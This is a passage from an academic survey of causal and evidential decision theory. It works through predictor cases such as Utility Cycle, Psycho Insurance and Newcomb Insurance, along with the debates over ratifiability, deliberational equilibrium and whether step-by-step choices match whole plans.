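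Which choice becomes final might depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair, so she has in effect randomised without deciding to. Neal concludes that a predictor who relies on statistical patterns couldn't foresee her choice with the accuracy that Newcomb Insurance requires. He leaves open whether the argument extends to Adversarial Offer. If it does, a buyer who keeps switching between B1 and B2 would make money. But the argument wouldn't help a buyer who acts on his first calculation, or a program whose switching the seller can reproduce by running the code.

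Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts could predict such a choice, and that an agent who knew about the simulation couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she were the simulation, her choice would cause the prediction. He argues that this gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The same idea doesn't stop the agent from buying a box in a variant of Adversarial Offer from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulated agent doesn't take. If the simulated agent takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random for the $3. The best policy to fix in advance is to take neither box. But suppose the agent expects to follow that policy and is unsure whether she is the simulated agent. If she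 is, the real agent will take neither box, so it makes no difference where the money goes. If she is the real agent, each box costs $1 and is worth $1.50 on average. She therefore has a reason to take a box and no reason not to.

### Does CDT really recommend buying a box?

Schwarz denies that it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses the credences he had before he began to deliberate. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must be ratifiable, meaning that it has the highest U at the moment of choice, when the buyer has taken account of what he is about to do. None of his three options is ratifiable, because if he is about to buy one box, he expects the other to be full, and if he is about to buy nothing, he expects both to be full.

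According to Schwarz, the causal decision theorist should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing. So she has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid the choice.

If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box. If so, the buyer again has no reason to pay on Monday. But he also understands the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option here. On that view, a buyer who expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay on Monday to avoid it. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be. He would be more troubled if CDT permitted a series of choices that added up to a sure loss, but he doesn't think it does here, because it never permits the purchase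 on Tuesday.

The program with known source code is a buyer of this second kind. Schwarz's version of CDT recommends neither buying a box nor declining. The intuition that declining is better can't come from comparing causal expected utilities, since buying nothing never has the highest U. Two Rooms raises the same difficulty. Spencer assumes that a follower of CDT can be sure she would take a box in Room 2. If the Frustrater can foresee how her indecision would end, Schwarz's version permits no stable choice in that room. She then can't use the theory to predict what she would do there, so it doesn't determine which room she should enter.

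## What if every sequence of choices the theory permits is dominated?

Schwarz can resist the verdict in Two Rooms because no choice in the second room is stable. That reply doesn't carry over to Utility Cycle, the case in which Gallow's agents pay to swap boxes, because one of the two options in the last choice has the higher U whatever the agent expects to do.

### Three boxes in a cycle

Without the swapping, an agent makes a single choice among three boxes, A, B and C. A predictor has already forecast which one she will take. He left the forecast box empty, put $100 in the next one (B follows A, C follows B and A follows C), and put an invoice for $100 in the third. Whichever box she takes, there is an 80% chance that he forecast it and a 10% chance that he forecast each of the other two.

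| Box | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Let a, b and c be her credences that she will take A, B and C. Her credence that he forecast C is then 0.8c + 0.1(a + b), or 0.1 + 0.7c, and the other two forecasts work the same way. In dollars, the U of A is therefore 70(c − b), the U of B is 70(a − c) and the U of C is 70(b − a). Each box's U rises with her credence that she will take the box before it in the cycle and falls with her credence that she will take the box after it.

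If she thinks the three are equally likely, every box is worth $0 to her. Once she is sure of taking one, the next box along looks $70 better, so no box is ratifiable.

Now suppose someone removes C. There is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly forecast that she would take it. B pays $100 more than A if he forecast A or B, and $200 less if he forecast C. B's advantage is therefore 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, however likely she thinks she is to take A. The general rule gives the same result, since U(A) is 70a − 70 and U(B) is 70a when c is zero. By the same reasoning, C beats B by $70 when only B and C are on offer, and A beats C by $70 when only A and C are.

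### Paying $60 to swap

In the two-stage version, an assistant takes the agent's order for a box and then offers to fetch the next box along instead, for $60. The forecast is about the box she ends up with, and she knows from the start that the offer is coming. Suppose she has ordered A, and let a now be her credence that she will keep it. She can no longer end up with C, so

U(keep A) = 70a − 70

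U(swap for B) = 70a − 60.

Swapping is $10 better at every value of a. The same is true if she ordered B or C, so she will pay at the second stage whatever she does at the first. The box she ends up with averages $0, since it is empty 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to hold the bill or the $100. She therefore loses $60 on average. A follower of EDT values keeping at $0 and swapping at −$60, so she keeps her box and breaks even.

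The predictor needn't be this reliable. If his reliability is r, the next box along is worth 150r − 50 dollars more than the one she holds, which exceeds the $60 fee once r is above about 73%. Some fee is worth paying as long as he does better than a random guess among the three boxes.

Because he made the forecast before she ordered anything, the three forecasts are legitimate columns for a table of plans:

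| Plan | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, keep it | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Order A, swap for B | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| Order B, keep it | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Order B, swap for C | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |
| Order C, keep it | −$100 | $100 | $0 |
| Order C, swap for A | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |

Ordering B and keeping it pays $60 more in every column than ordering A and swapping for B. Every other swapping plan is likewise dominated by ordering the final box at the start and keeping it. No plan dominates any of the three keeping plans, because each has the highest payoff in one column. An agent who used CDT to choose among whole plans would pick one of these three, but one who uses it one step at a time never completes any of them.

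None of the swapping plans is a sure loss, because each wins $40 under one forecast. If the predictor were infallible, the agent would be certain of losing $60, but only because she would be certain which forecast he had made.

In Psycho Insurance and Ahmed's Insurance, too, a stepwise follower of CDT always carries out a dominated plan when the predictor is reliable enough. But so does a follower of EDT, and the two theories agree about the final bet. In Utility Cycle, the theories disagree about the final choice, and the follower of EDT carries out an undominated plan.

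The agent values the boxes differently once she orders one. If she was evenly undecided beforehand, her credence that the predictor forecast C was one third, and at that credence A and B are worth the same. Ordering A rules out ending up with C, so that credence falls to 10%, and B becomes worth $70 more than A. As in Ahmed's Insurance, she could have worked this out in advance.

### How little causal decision theory the case needs

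Gallow's argument relies on what he calls Minimal CDT, a principle much weaker than orthodox CDT that covers only choices between two options. If one option would have the higher U whichever the agent chose, she must choose that option. Minimal CDT therefore requires swapping, because an agent who is sure she will keep A values keeping at $0 and swapping at $10, and an agent who is sure she will swap values keeping at −$70 and swapping at −$60.

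Minimal CDT doesn't imply anything about what to do in cases like Death in Damascus, so philosophers who have revised CDT because of those cases can still accept minimal CDT. Gallow is one of them, and he also lists Ralph Wedgwood, David Barnett, Abelard Podgorski and Spencer, along with Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, who think an agent should keep updating her credences as she deliberates. None of these revisions stops the agent from paying the $60.

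A causal decision theorist might object even to this much, because swapping doesn't strictly dominate keeping. An agent who ordered A does much better to keep it if the predictor forecast C. But in the comments under Schwarz's post on dynamic consistency, Gallow considers an infallible predictor. The agent then gives no credence to a forecast of C, and swapping pays $40 more under each of the other two forecasts. This is the argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, with smaller sums. Weatherson sorts causal theories into four families that disagree about unstable choices, but he counts accepting this kind of argument as part of what makes a theory causal.

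### Two principles about menus

The cycle also seems to break two principles about how choices from different menus should relate. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option can't make an impermissible choice permissible. Gallow illustrates this with a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, in which a diner chooses steak over chicken, then switches to chicken on hearing that there is also fish. Under Minimal CDT, each of the three boxes is impermissible when the only alternative is the next box in the cycle. So if any box is permissible when all three are available, adding the third box made it permissible.

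The other principle, which Gallow calls normal-form extensive-form equivalence, connects choosing at once with choosing in stages. If an agent is permitted to pass up X when X, Y and Z are all on offer, she is also permitted to pass it up when she must first take or leave X, and chooses between Y and Z only if she leaves it. Gallow restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected.

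If A comes first, an agent who leaves it will take C, because C beats B. Her first choice is therefore effectively between A and C, and she must take A. If B comes first, leaving it would lead to A, which is worse than B, so she must take B. Suppose instead that she chooses among all three boxes at once. If B is permissible, she may pass up A, so by the principle she may also pass it up when it comes first, which Minimal CDT forbids. If B isn't permissible, she may pass up B, and the same conflict arises when B comes first.

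This agent will even pay to change the order in which she is offered the boxes. In Gallow's Pay or A, she can spend $60 to be offered B first instead of A. She knows that she will end up with B if she pays and with A if she doesn't. The numbers are the same as in the swap, so she pays. She could have had B for free by not paying, refusing A and then choosing B.

### When is a small menu part of a larger one?

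Some causal decision theorists would give up a principle. Wedgwood and Barnett reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Harper has argued that no option is permissible in similar cases. Gallow keeps both principles but argues that they don't apply, because the choice between A and B isn't a genuine part of the choice among A, B and C.

Other cases show why the distinction is needed. A guest at her boss's house takes soda when the choice is soda or beer, because she doesn't want to look like a drunkard. Offered whiskey as well, she takes beer, which now looks moderate. Her choices are consistent, because the offer of whiskey changes how choosing either of the other drinks makes her look.

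On a simple account, the smaller choice is part of the larger one if the options they share have the same payoffs in each state and are equally good evidence about the states. The guest's two choices fail this test, but the choices between boxes pass it. Gallow therefore adds the condition that the extra option must not create a cycle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. A pairwise preference is the one it would be rational to have if only those two options were available. Without C, the agent has a reason to prefer B to A. Adding C also gives her a reason to prefer A to B, since A is better than C and C is better than B, so C isn't irrelevant.

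B is better than A only while a forecast of C is unlikely, so a simpler explanation might appeal to the agent's credences. Gallow considers requiring each state to have the same probability in both choices, but objects that deliberation changes those probabilities, so an agent would move from one decision to another merely by thinking. Requiring the same credences about her own acts would be worse, because the independence principle would then apply only if she was certain not to take the extra option.

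With the added condition, neither principle applies to the three boxes, and Gallow shows that Minimal CDT need never conflict with either principle. His proof relies on a theory that satisfies Minimal CDT and both principles, which he developed earlier in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. He ranks options by listing the pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and striking out any that would complete a cycle with stronger ones. In one example, the strengths are 115 for P over Q, 80 for Q over R and 15 for R over P, so the last is struck out and P ranks first. In Utility Cycle, the three preferences are equally strong, so any one of them can be struck out. Each choice puts a different box first, so all three boxes are permissible.

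The amended principles still rule out orthodox CDT. In Gallow's Fortunate Prediction, boxes F and F* hold $50 each if an 80% reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take either of them, and box G holds $60 if he forecast that she would take G. If she thinks the three choices equally likely, she values F at $30 and G at $24. If F* is removed and she thinks the remaining two equally likely, she values F at $25 and G at $30. Orthodox CDT therefore permits her to take F when all three boxes are available, but not when only F and G are. The case involves no cycle, so the theory still violates the independence principle.

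The repair shows that someone who accepts Minimal CDT can also accept the two amended principles, but it can't support Minimal CDT itself. A diner who preferred steak to chicken, chicken to fish and fish to steak could use the same excuse for ordering chicken, unless his preferences were irrational to begin with. Gallow's condition refers to rational preferences, so it excuses the agent in Utility Cycle only if her pairwise preferences are rational. A critic who thinks she shouldn't pay to swap will deny that they are.

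The agent's behaviour doesn't change. She has only two options at the second stage, so neither needs to be struck out, and she pays. Gallow accepts this and falls back on his comparison with the tragedy of the commons.

### Does the predictor give causalists worse boxes?

Causalists usually excuse the two-boxer's poverty by pointing to her worse opportunities. Wells defends this excuse in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed one-boxers get rich and green-eyed two-boxers don't, but this doesn't count in favor of one-boxing. Wells concludes that differences in wealth are evidence about rationality only when the people compared had the same opportunities.

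Gallow thinks this defence fails in Utility Cycle. An agent who was indifferent between any two of the boxes would never pay to swap, and would do better in exactly the same environment. Schwarz disagrees. He compares two people whom the predictor expects to order A. If the first follows EDT, the predictor expects her to keep it, so A is empty and B holds $100. If the second follows CDT, he expects her to swap, so A holds the bill and B is empty. When the assistant makes the offer, the causalist has the worse pair of boxes, and she would have been in the same position if the predictor had expected her to order B or C. With an 80% reliable predictor, the average results after ordering A are:

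| Agent | If she keeps A | If she swaps for B |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT, who will swap | −$70 | −$60 |
| Follower of EDT, who will keep | $0 | $10 |

This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Swapping is $10 better in each row, but the people who swap are in the worse row. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) has a two-boxer propose testing such choices by asking how the alternative would have done in the chooser's own circumstances. The causalist's swap passes, since keeping A would have cost her another $10. So Schwarz is right that the $60 gap between the two groups doesn't show that swapping is a mistake.

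His comparison matches people by the box they order, but they can also be matched by the box they end up with, which is what the predictor forecasts. A causalist might order A and swap it for B, while an evidentialist orders B and keeps it. The predictor is 80% likely to have forecast B in either case, and the predictor's errors are distributed the same way, so the two people find the same sums in the same boxes equally often. But one of them pays $60 more for box B. On this comparison, Gallow's claim about the environment is correct. No such match is possible in Newcomb's problem, because the two-boxer's plan dominates the one-boxer's but usually comes with an empty box.

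Schwarz's comparison is the right one for the choice between keeping and swapping, because by then the agent has already ordered a box and can't order another. But unequal opportunities can't excuse the whole sequence. The plan that dominates hers was available with the same boxes, and the predictor doesn't treat an agent who carries it out any better.

Gallow points out that causalists who excuse the sequence must give up one of their own arguments. Wells describes a box that holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, decided by a fair coin toss. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has predicted which she will do and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and he predicted that she would take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and he predicted that she would pay. Otherwise, he set the light by tossing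 a coin. Before she chooses, she can look at the light or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose he is infallible and she follows EDT. If she sees the light on, paying for the box has an evidential value of $3,000 and taking it for nothing about $2,667. If she sees it off, the values are about −$3,667 and −$4,000. She would pay for the box either way. She doesn't want to do that, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for nothing. She loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gave both of them the same opportunities, and Wells concludes that EDT is at fault.

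The evidentialist could have looked and still taken the box for nothing, which would have left her $2,000 better off whatever it held. The agent in Pay or A could likewise have had B for $60 less. Gallow concludes that anyone who accepts Wells's argument has to abandon Minimal CDT as well.

Ahmed rejects Wells's argument in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells's example can be turned into four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. As Weatherson reports the objection, the EDT follower and the CDT follower aren't in equivalent situations at the first stage, because each knows which theory she will follow at the second. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what they will do, so the objection would equally rule out the argument that one-boxers are richer.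 It would also rule out comparing the two groups in Utility Cycle, where one agent knows that she will swap and the other knows that she won't. It wouldn't affect the comparison between a causalist's own plans, one of which gets her the same box for $60 less.

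## Do stable choices bring the plan and the steps back together?

In Utility Cycle, the agent pays to swap no matter what she expects to do, but in Psycho Insurance, whether pressing the button looks worthwhile depends on how likely she thinks she is to press it. If she notices that she is leaning towards pressing it, she gains evidence about the forecast. Some causal decision theorists hold that she must take this evidence into account before she acts, and that CDT yields a verdict only once her credences have stopped changing.

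### Deliberating until the credences settle

According to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Skyrms was discussing the idea in 1982, with a "mean demon" whose victim is in much the same position as the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) applies it to Egan's psychopath button. Johnny values pressing the button at 10 if he isn't a psychopath and at −100 if he is, since he would then die too. Not pressing is worth 0. He starts out 1% confident that he is a psychopath, so U for pressing is 0.01 × −100 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. If he were sure he would press, he would be 90% confident that he is a psychopath, and U for pressing would be −89.

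In Arntzenius's solution, Johnny changes his mind gradually. Since pressing looks better at first, he becomes a little more confident that he will press. This makes him a little more confident that he is a psychopath, and he recalculates. At each step he raises his credence only in acts that are better than the status quo, which is the average value of his options weighted by how likely he thinks he is to choose each. He stops when he is about 10% confident that he will press and about 9% confident that he is a psychopath, because pressing is then worth 0, the same as not pressing.

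Credences that this procedure leaves unchanged are in equilibrium. If there are finitely many acts and states, and small changes in credence never cause sudden jumps in the procedure's output, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium. There may be several, and the one an agent reaches can depend on her initial credences. Arntzenius therefore adds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium with at least as much expected utility as any other.

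The theory specifies only how confident Johnny should be that he will perform each act, not which act he should perform, and Arntzenius admits this is odd. He prefers it to saying that Johnny should press with a certain chance, because people rarely have a device that would act for them with chances they choose, and having one would give them extra options.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) agrees that an agent shouldn't make a binding choice until she has used all her evidence about what her acts would cause. But he thinks that in a case like Johnny's, she may rationally do something she knows she will regret.

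### Joyce's reply to Ahmed

Joyce returned to the subject in a chapter of Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018). In a review headed *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, Spencer says the chapter's two main claims are that rationality requires an agent to reach a certain psychological equilibrium when she decides, and that CDT never gives bad advice to an agent who has reached it.

In his review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow explains how this is meant to work in a variant of Dicing with Death. An agent must drink one of two vials, and a predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one he expects her to drink. For a tiny fee, she can let a coin choose, and he can't predict how it will land. Paying seems sensible, because she has a 50% chance of survival if she uses the coin and a 40% chance if she chooses for herself.

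On Joyce's view, she should deliberate until she thinks she is equally likely to drink from either vial. Each vial then offers a 50% chance of survival, so the coin isn't worth the fee. But if she starts to choose the left vial, she gains evidence that it holds the poison, and the right one looks better. Joyce answers that she stops deliberating and picks. Picking, in his sense, means selecting among equally good options without responding to differences in their value, so a last-minute preference for the other vial doesn't make her reconsider.

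Joyce thinks the coin is tempting because people confuse this choice with another, in which the agent first decides whether to use the coin and picks a vial later if she doesn't. Under CDT, she should pay for the coin in that case. Her later pick, like the choice of a box in Two Rooms, is a future event, and she can expect it to go badly 60% of the time.

Gallow doesn't see why the two cases should differ. In both, the picking happens after rational deliberation has ended, and it is more likely than not to end in poison. If the agent should expect her pick to go badly when it is a separate decision, she should arguably expect the same when it comes just after she stops deliberating. Joyce can answer that each vial is an option and picking between them isn't, but this restates the difference Gallow wants explained. His answer also means that settled credences don't remove the conflict between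 choosing now and choosing later.

Stable choices also don't change the verdict on the envelope. Spencer gives a version of The Frustrater in which, if the predictor expects the agent to take the envelope, he tosses a coin to decide which box to fill. In equilibrium, the agent is 50% confident that each box holds the $100, so CDT still forbids taking the $40 envelope, which Spencer considers the only rational choice.

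### Three settled states in Psycho Insurance

Schwarz applies equilibrium to whole sequences of choices and distinguishes two versions of CDT. Permissive CDT allows an agent to choose any ratifiable option. Best-equilibrium CDT allows her to choose a ratifiable option only if its U is at least as high as that of any other ratifiable option, where each option's U is calculated for when she is sure of choosing it.

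Suppose that the predictor in Psycho Insurance is infallible and would foresee what the agent ended up doing even if she never made up her mind. Without the bet, she could settle only by being evenly undecided about the button, since each act looks worse than the other once she is sure of it. But she knows that she will take the bet, which pays $2 more if the forecast was right than if it was wrong. This is enough to make each act the better one for an agent who is sure of it. Schwarz finds three apparent equilibria at the first stage:

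| State of mind | Expected total | Best she could expect from an act she isn't settled on |
|---|---|---|
| Sure she will press | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Sure she won't press | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Evenly undecided | $0 | −$0.50 |

The first two rows follow from the payoffs of the plans that include the bet. In the third row, she thinks she is equally likely to press after a forecast of pressing, losing $0.50, or to not press after a forecast of not pressing, gaining $0.50. With a 90% reliable predictor, the three totals would be −$0.50, $0.30 and −$0.10.

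Gradual deliberation doesn't reliably keep her away from the sure loss. If her credence that she will press is q, pressing is worth −0.50 and not pressing is worth 0.50 − 2q. Pressing is therefore better whenever q is above 0.5, so an agent who starts at 0.7 grows more confident that she will press until she is certain of it. An agent who starts at 0.3 becomes certain that she won't. A credence of exactly 0.5 is also an equilibrium, but any small change moves her further away from it. Joyce's demand that she use all her evidence wouldn't help either, because an agent who is sure she will press has already taken account of what this indicates about the forecast.

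Best-equilibrium CDT prevents the sure loss because it requires the agent not to press. Schwarz uses this case as a reason to prefer best-equilibrium CDT to permissive CDT. He replies to Ahmed that an agent who starts out 70% confident that the predictor forecast pressing shouldn't keep that confidence. If she becomes convinced that not pressing is right, she also becomes convinced that the predictor foresaw she wouldn't press.

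It is less clear what should convince her. At 70%, U is −$0.50 for pressing and −$0.90 for not pressing, so comparing U favours pressing. Arntzenius would say that an ideally rational agent never has those credences. But someone who does have them needs a reason to prefer the other equilibrium, and its advantage is that it indicates a better forecast. Once she is sure of choosing an option, its U equals its evidential value. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore uses the causal test to eliminate options and ranks the remaining ones as EDT would.

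A causal decision theorist ignores this kind of good news in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz could reply that in Newcomb's problem the news favours one-boxing, which fails the causal test, whereas in Psycho Insurance the agent uses it only to choose between two options that pass. This makes the rule consistent, but it doesn't explain why such news should count as a tie-breaker if it doesn't count against a causal advantage.

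The agent who doesn't press goes on to take the bet, so she carries out the same dominated plan under best-equilibrium CDT as under EDT.

### Would pressing really be stable?

Schwarz also doubts that permissive CDT allows the sure loss, because he questions what the agent would bet after the other act. The table assumes that if an agent who is sure she will press didn't press, she would still trust the predictor, take the bet and lose $1.50. If she still believed that he had forecast pressing, she would decline the bet and get $0, so pressing wouldn't be stable.

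Schwarz supports this second reading with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a two-boxer enjoys discovering that she was wrong, and values the experience at $2,000. Suppose also that if she took only one box, she would expect to find a million dollars in it. She would then be surprised to find it empty, and the surprise would be worth more to her than the $1,000 she gets by taking both, so CDT would forbid her to take both boxes. This seems wrong, since she already knows that the box is empty.

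But the same reading also gives an agent who is sure she won't press a reason to press, just as it gave reasons for both first acts in Ahmed's Insurance. She expects $0.50 from not pressing, but she would expect $1 from pressing, because she would still believe that the predictor forecast not pressing. So the argument that saves permissive CDT from the sure loss also eliminates the equilibrium that best-equilibrium CDT recommends. The agent would have no stable first act and would still complete a dominated plan.

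### Indecision between two dominated plans

Schwarz argues that an agent who chose a whole plan in Psycho Insurance need not settle on declining the bet, even though both plans that include the bet are dominated. If the predictor foresees how her indecision will end, he argues, her only stable state is to be evenly undecided between the plan to press and bet and the plan to bet without pressing.

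This state isn't stable by the usual test. The two forecasts are equally likely, so each dominated plan has a U of −$0.50 and each undominated plan has a U of $0. On Arntzenius's procedure, the status quo is −$0.50, so she would become more confident of the undominated plans and less confident of the dominated ones.

Schwarz gets a different result because he assigns a value to the state of indecision itself. The predictor foresees how the agent's indecision will end, so she is equally likely to win or lose $0.50, and the state is worth $0 on average. Choosing either dominated plan outright would be worth −$0.50, because what she does would no longer be correlated with what the predictor foresaw, so she has no reason to settle on either. Neither undominated plan is worth more than $0, so she has no reason to switch to one of them.

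By the same method, indecision between the two undominated plans is worth −$0.50. Half the time she ends up pressing after a pressing forecast and loses $1, and half the time she does neither and gets $0. Choosing outright to do neither is worth $0, so she would not stay undecided.

Schwarz concludes that planning and stepwise choice agree, because she should take the bet on either approach. This doesn't contradict the proof that a dominated plan never ranks first, since he ranks neither dominated plan first, and a state of indecision doesn't count as an option. But however her indecision ends, she will have carried out a dominated plan.

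The agreement also depends on a perfect predictor, because the state of indecision only ties with the undominated plans and is worth less than they are if he can make mistakes. If he is right with probability r, pressing and betting still averages −$0.50, betting without pressing averages 2r − 1.5 dollars, and indecision between them is worth r − 1 dollars. At 90% reliability, indecision is worth −$0.10, while doing neither is worth $0.

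On Schwarz's method, an agent predicts how her indecision will end, so she takes into account the correlation between that outcome and the forecast. Joyce's agent ignores this correlation when she picks a vial. If she valued her indecision as Schwarz does, she would put her chance of survival at 40% and would have a reason to pay for the coin. In Psycho Insurance, an agent who uses the same method values indecision more than either act it might lead to, because there the correlation works in her favour.

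If the predictor can't foresee how indecision will end, the dominated plans are no longer attractive in a planning choice. Each forecast is equally likely however the indecision ends, so indecision between the dominated plans is worth −$0.50. The stable state is indecision between the two undominated plans. The planner is sure that she should decline the bet, but if she decides against pressing at the first stage, she should take the bet at the second. Schwarz doesn't find this mismatch serious, because CDT never recommended neither pressing nor betting as the best plan. He would worry if CDT recommended one plan as best and then recommended departing from it.

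### When can an agent carry out a stable plan?

Schwarz asks more generally whether CDT can do that. He considers agents who are rational, keep the same basic desires and learn nothing relevant about the world between their choices. He calls a plan choosable if it would be a rational choice in a planning choice. Two of his principles connect choosable plans with the steps:

- The implementation principle: if a plan is choosable, then at each choice point the agent could rationally choose the act it specifies.
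- The continuation principle: if a plan is choosable at the start, then once she has carried out part of it, the rest is still choosable.

Under the continuation principle, the agent takes her earlier acts as given and treats the rest of the plan as one choice. The implementation principle requires her to choose each act separately, including the first.

Permissive CDT satisfies the continuation principle. The proof relies on a lemma, which says that if a plan P is ratifiable, the remaining part of P still has the highest U of all the ways to continue, given the credences she has when she is sure of carrying out P. For P to be ratifiable, every plan Q must satisfy

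Σ C(k | P) · u(P, k) ≥ Σ C(k | P) · u(Q, k).

This includes every Q that starts with the same acts as P and differs only later. Comparing P with such a Q is the same as comparing two ways to continue after the shared start. No such Q has a higher U than P, so no continuation has a higher U than the rest of P.

Schwarz states the lemma for versions of CDT that assess an act by supposing that the agent performs it, so he needs two assumptions. The first is that supposing she acts differently later doesn't change what she has already done. The second is that if supposing a later act leaves her certain of her earlier acts, then supposing the later act alone gives the same results as supposing it together with the earlier ones. He considers both assumptions fairly uncontroversial.

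The continuation principle follows from the lemma if we add only that, partway through P, the agent's credences about the states are C(k | P), the same ones that made P ratifiable at the start. This holds if she is sure she will finish P, because all she has learned by then is what she has done.

The implementation principle is harder to prove, because an agent who considers an act must also predict what she would do after it. Schwarz assumes that she is always certain what she would do. He also assumes that if she is certain she will perform an act and then finish the plan, she is certain that she would finish the plan on the supposition that she performs the act. If another act had a higher U at some stage than the one P specifies, she would know how she would continue after it, so that act and its continuation would together have a higher U than the rest of P, which the lemma rules out.

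No other plan dominates a ratifiable plan, because a ratifiable plan has the highest U under some credences. So if a problem has a ratifiable plan and the agent can foresee her own later acts, permissive CDT lets her complete an undominated plan one step at a time. This result is substantial, but it doesn't help in the main problem cases. If the predictor is reliable enough, Psycho Insurance, Ahmed's Insurance, Two Rooms and Utility Cycle have no ratifiable plan, so the implementation principle holds in them only vacuously.

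### Agents who can't foresee their own choices

An agent who knows she will be rational may still be unable to predict what she will do, because two later acts may both be permissible. Schwarz points out that an act that keeps both available might then be worth more than either of the plans it could lead to. He calls such cases "bizarre" and doesn't settle what happens in them.

In a friendlier version of Two Rooms, an agent may take $60 and leave, or enter a room and take one of two boxes. The predictor has put $100 in the box he expects she would take if she entered, and he is almost never wrong. She has no idea which box that is. When she chooses among plans, entering and taking a particular box has an expected value of $50, so taking the $60 ranks first. Being sure that she will take the $60 gives her no evidence about which box holds the $100, so this plan is ratifiable.

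But when she chooses one act at a time, entering is worth almost $100, because the box she would take is almost certainly the one he has filled. Under permissive CDT, she may therefore choose the plan of taking $60 but may not carry it out. The implementation principle fails, although choosing one act at a time makes her richer in this case.

Utility Cycle raises another difficulty, which Gallow put to Schwarz in the comments on Schwarz's post. None of the three plans in which the agent keeps her box is ratifiable. But if she is evenly undecided among them, she might end up following any of them from a rational state of mind. Gallow suggests extending the continuation principle to plans of this kind. The extended principle then seems to fail, because once she has ordered a box she must pay to swap it.

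Schwarz agrees that it appears to fail, at least if the predictor foresees how her indecision will end. If he doesn't, all three forecasts remain equally likely after she has ordered, so the boxes are all worth the same and she has no reason to pay. If he does, and the agent orders at random without seeing which box she got, she would keep it. But she would pay to swap as soon as she learned which box it was, whichever it was. Schwarz finds this worrying. He notes that his principles exclude information the agent couldn't have foreseen, which includes the result of her indecision, but he thinks it odd that information about her own choice should matter so much.

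### Newcomb Insurance With A Coin

The implementation principle can fail for best-equilibrium CDT even if the agent can predict all her later choices. Schwarz's example is the version of Newcomb Insurance in which she may toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor is infallible about her choices but can't foresee the coin, so if he expects her to toss it, each forecast is equally likely. Besides the payoffs, the table gives what each plan is worth to an agent who is sure of it, and the most that another plan would then offer her:

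| Plan | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing | Value if she is sure of it | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | $125 | $175 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 | $75 | $175 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 | $25 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 | −$25 | $75 |
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 | $25 | $75 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 | $75 | $75 |

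Only tossing the coin and betting "wrong" is ratifiable, so both versions of CDT choose it in a planning choice.

When she chooses one act at a time, she expects to bet "right" after taking one box or both, and "wrong" after tossing. This leaves three options at the first stage, all ratifiable. If she is sure she will take one box, she expects $125, and tossing would also bring $125. If she is sure she will take both, she expects $25, and tossing would also bring $25. If she is sure she will toss, she expects $75, and either alternative would bring $25.

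Permissive CDT allows all three, so she can carry out the plan of tossing and betting "wrong". Best-equilibrium CDT requires her to take one box, and she ends up with $125 by following a plan she couldn't have chosen at the start. Tossing and betting "wrong" weakly dominates that plan, and taking both boxes and betting "wrong" strictly dominates it, by $50 under each forecast.

So the agent does better on average without the power to choose both acts at once, and Schwarz says she shouldn't bind her later self even if she could. He attributes this to her opportunities, since only an agent who can settle on one box is certain to find it full. Causalists usually explain the wealth of one-boxers in the same way, but here the agent with the better opportunities follows CDT.

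The example depends on ties. If there is any chance that the predictor has wrongly forecast two-boxing, tossing is strictly better than taking one box, so taking one box is no longer ratifiable. With a 90% reliable predictor, an agent who is sure she will take one box expects $105 from doing so and $115 from tossing. Taking both boxes stops being ratifiable for the same reason. Tossing is then the only ratifiable option, and the steps match the plan. Charging a small fee for the coin wouldn't restore the conflict, because tossing would no longer tie for best in the planning choice.

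### Two Buttons

The continuation principle also fails for best-equilibrium CDT. In Schwarz's Two Buttons, an agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. An infallible predictor has forecast both decisions and wired the buttons accordingly:

| Plan | Forecast: first button only | Any other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press the first only | $12 | $0 |
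| Press the second only | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

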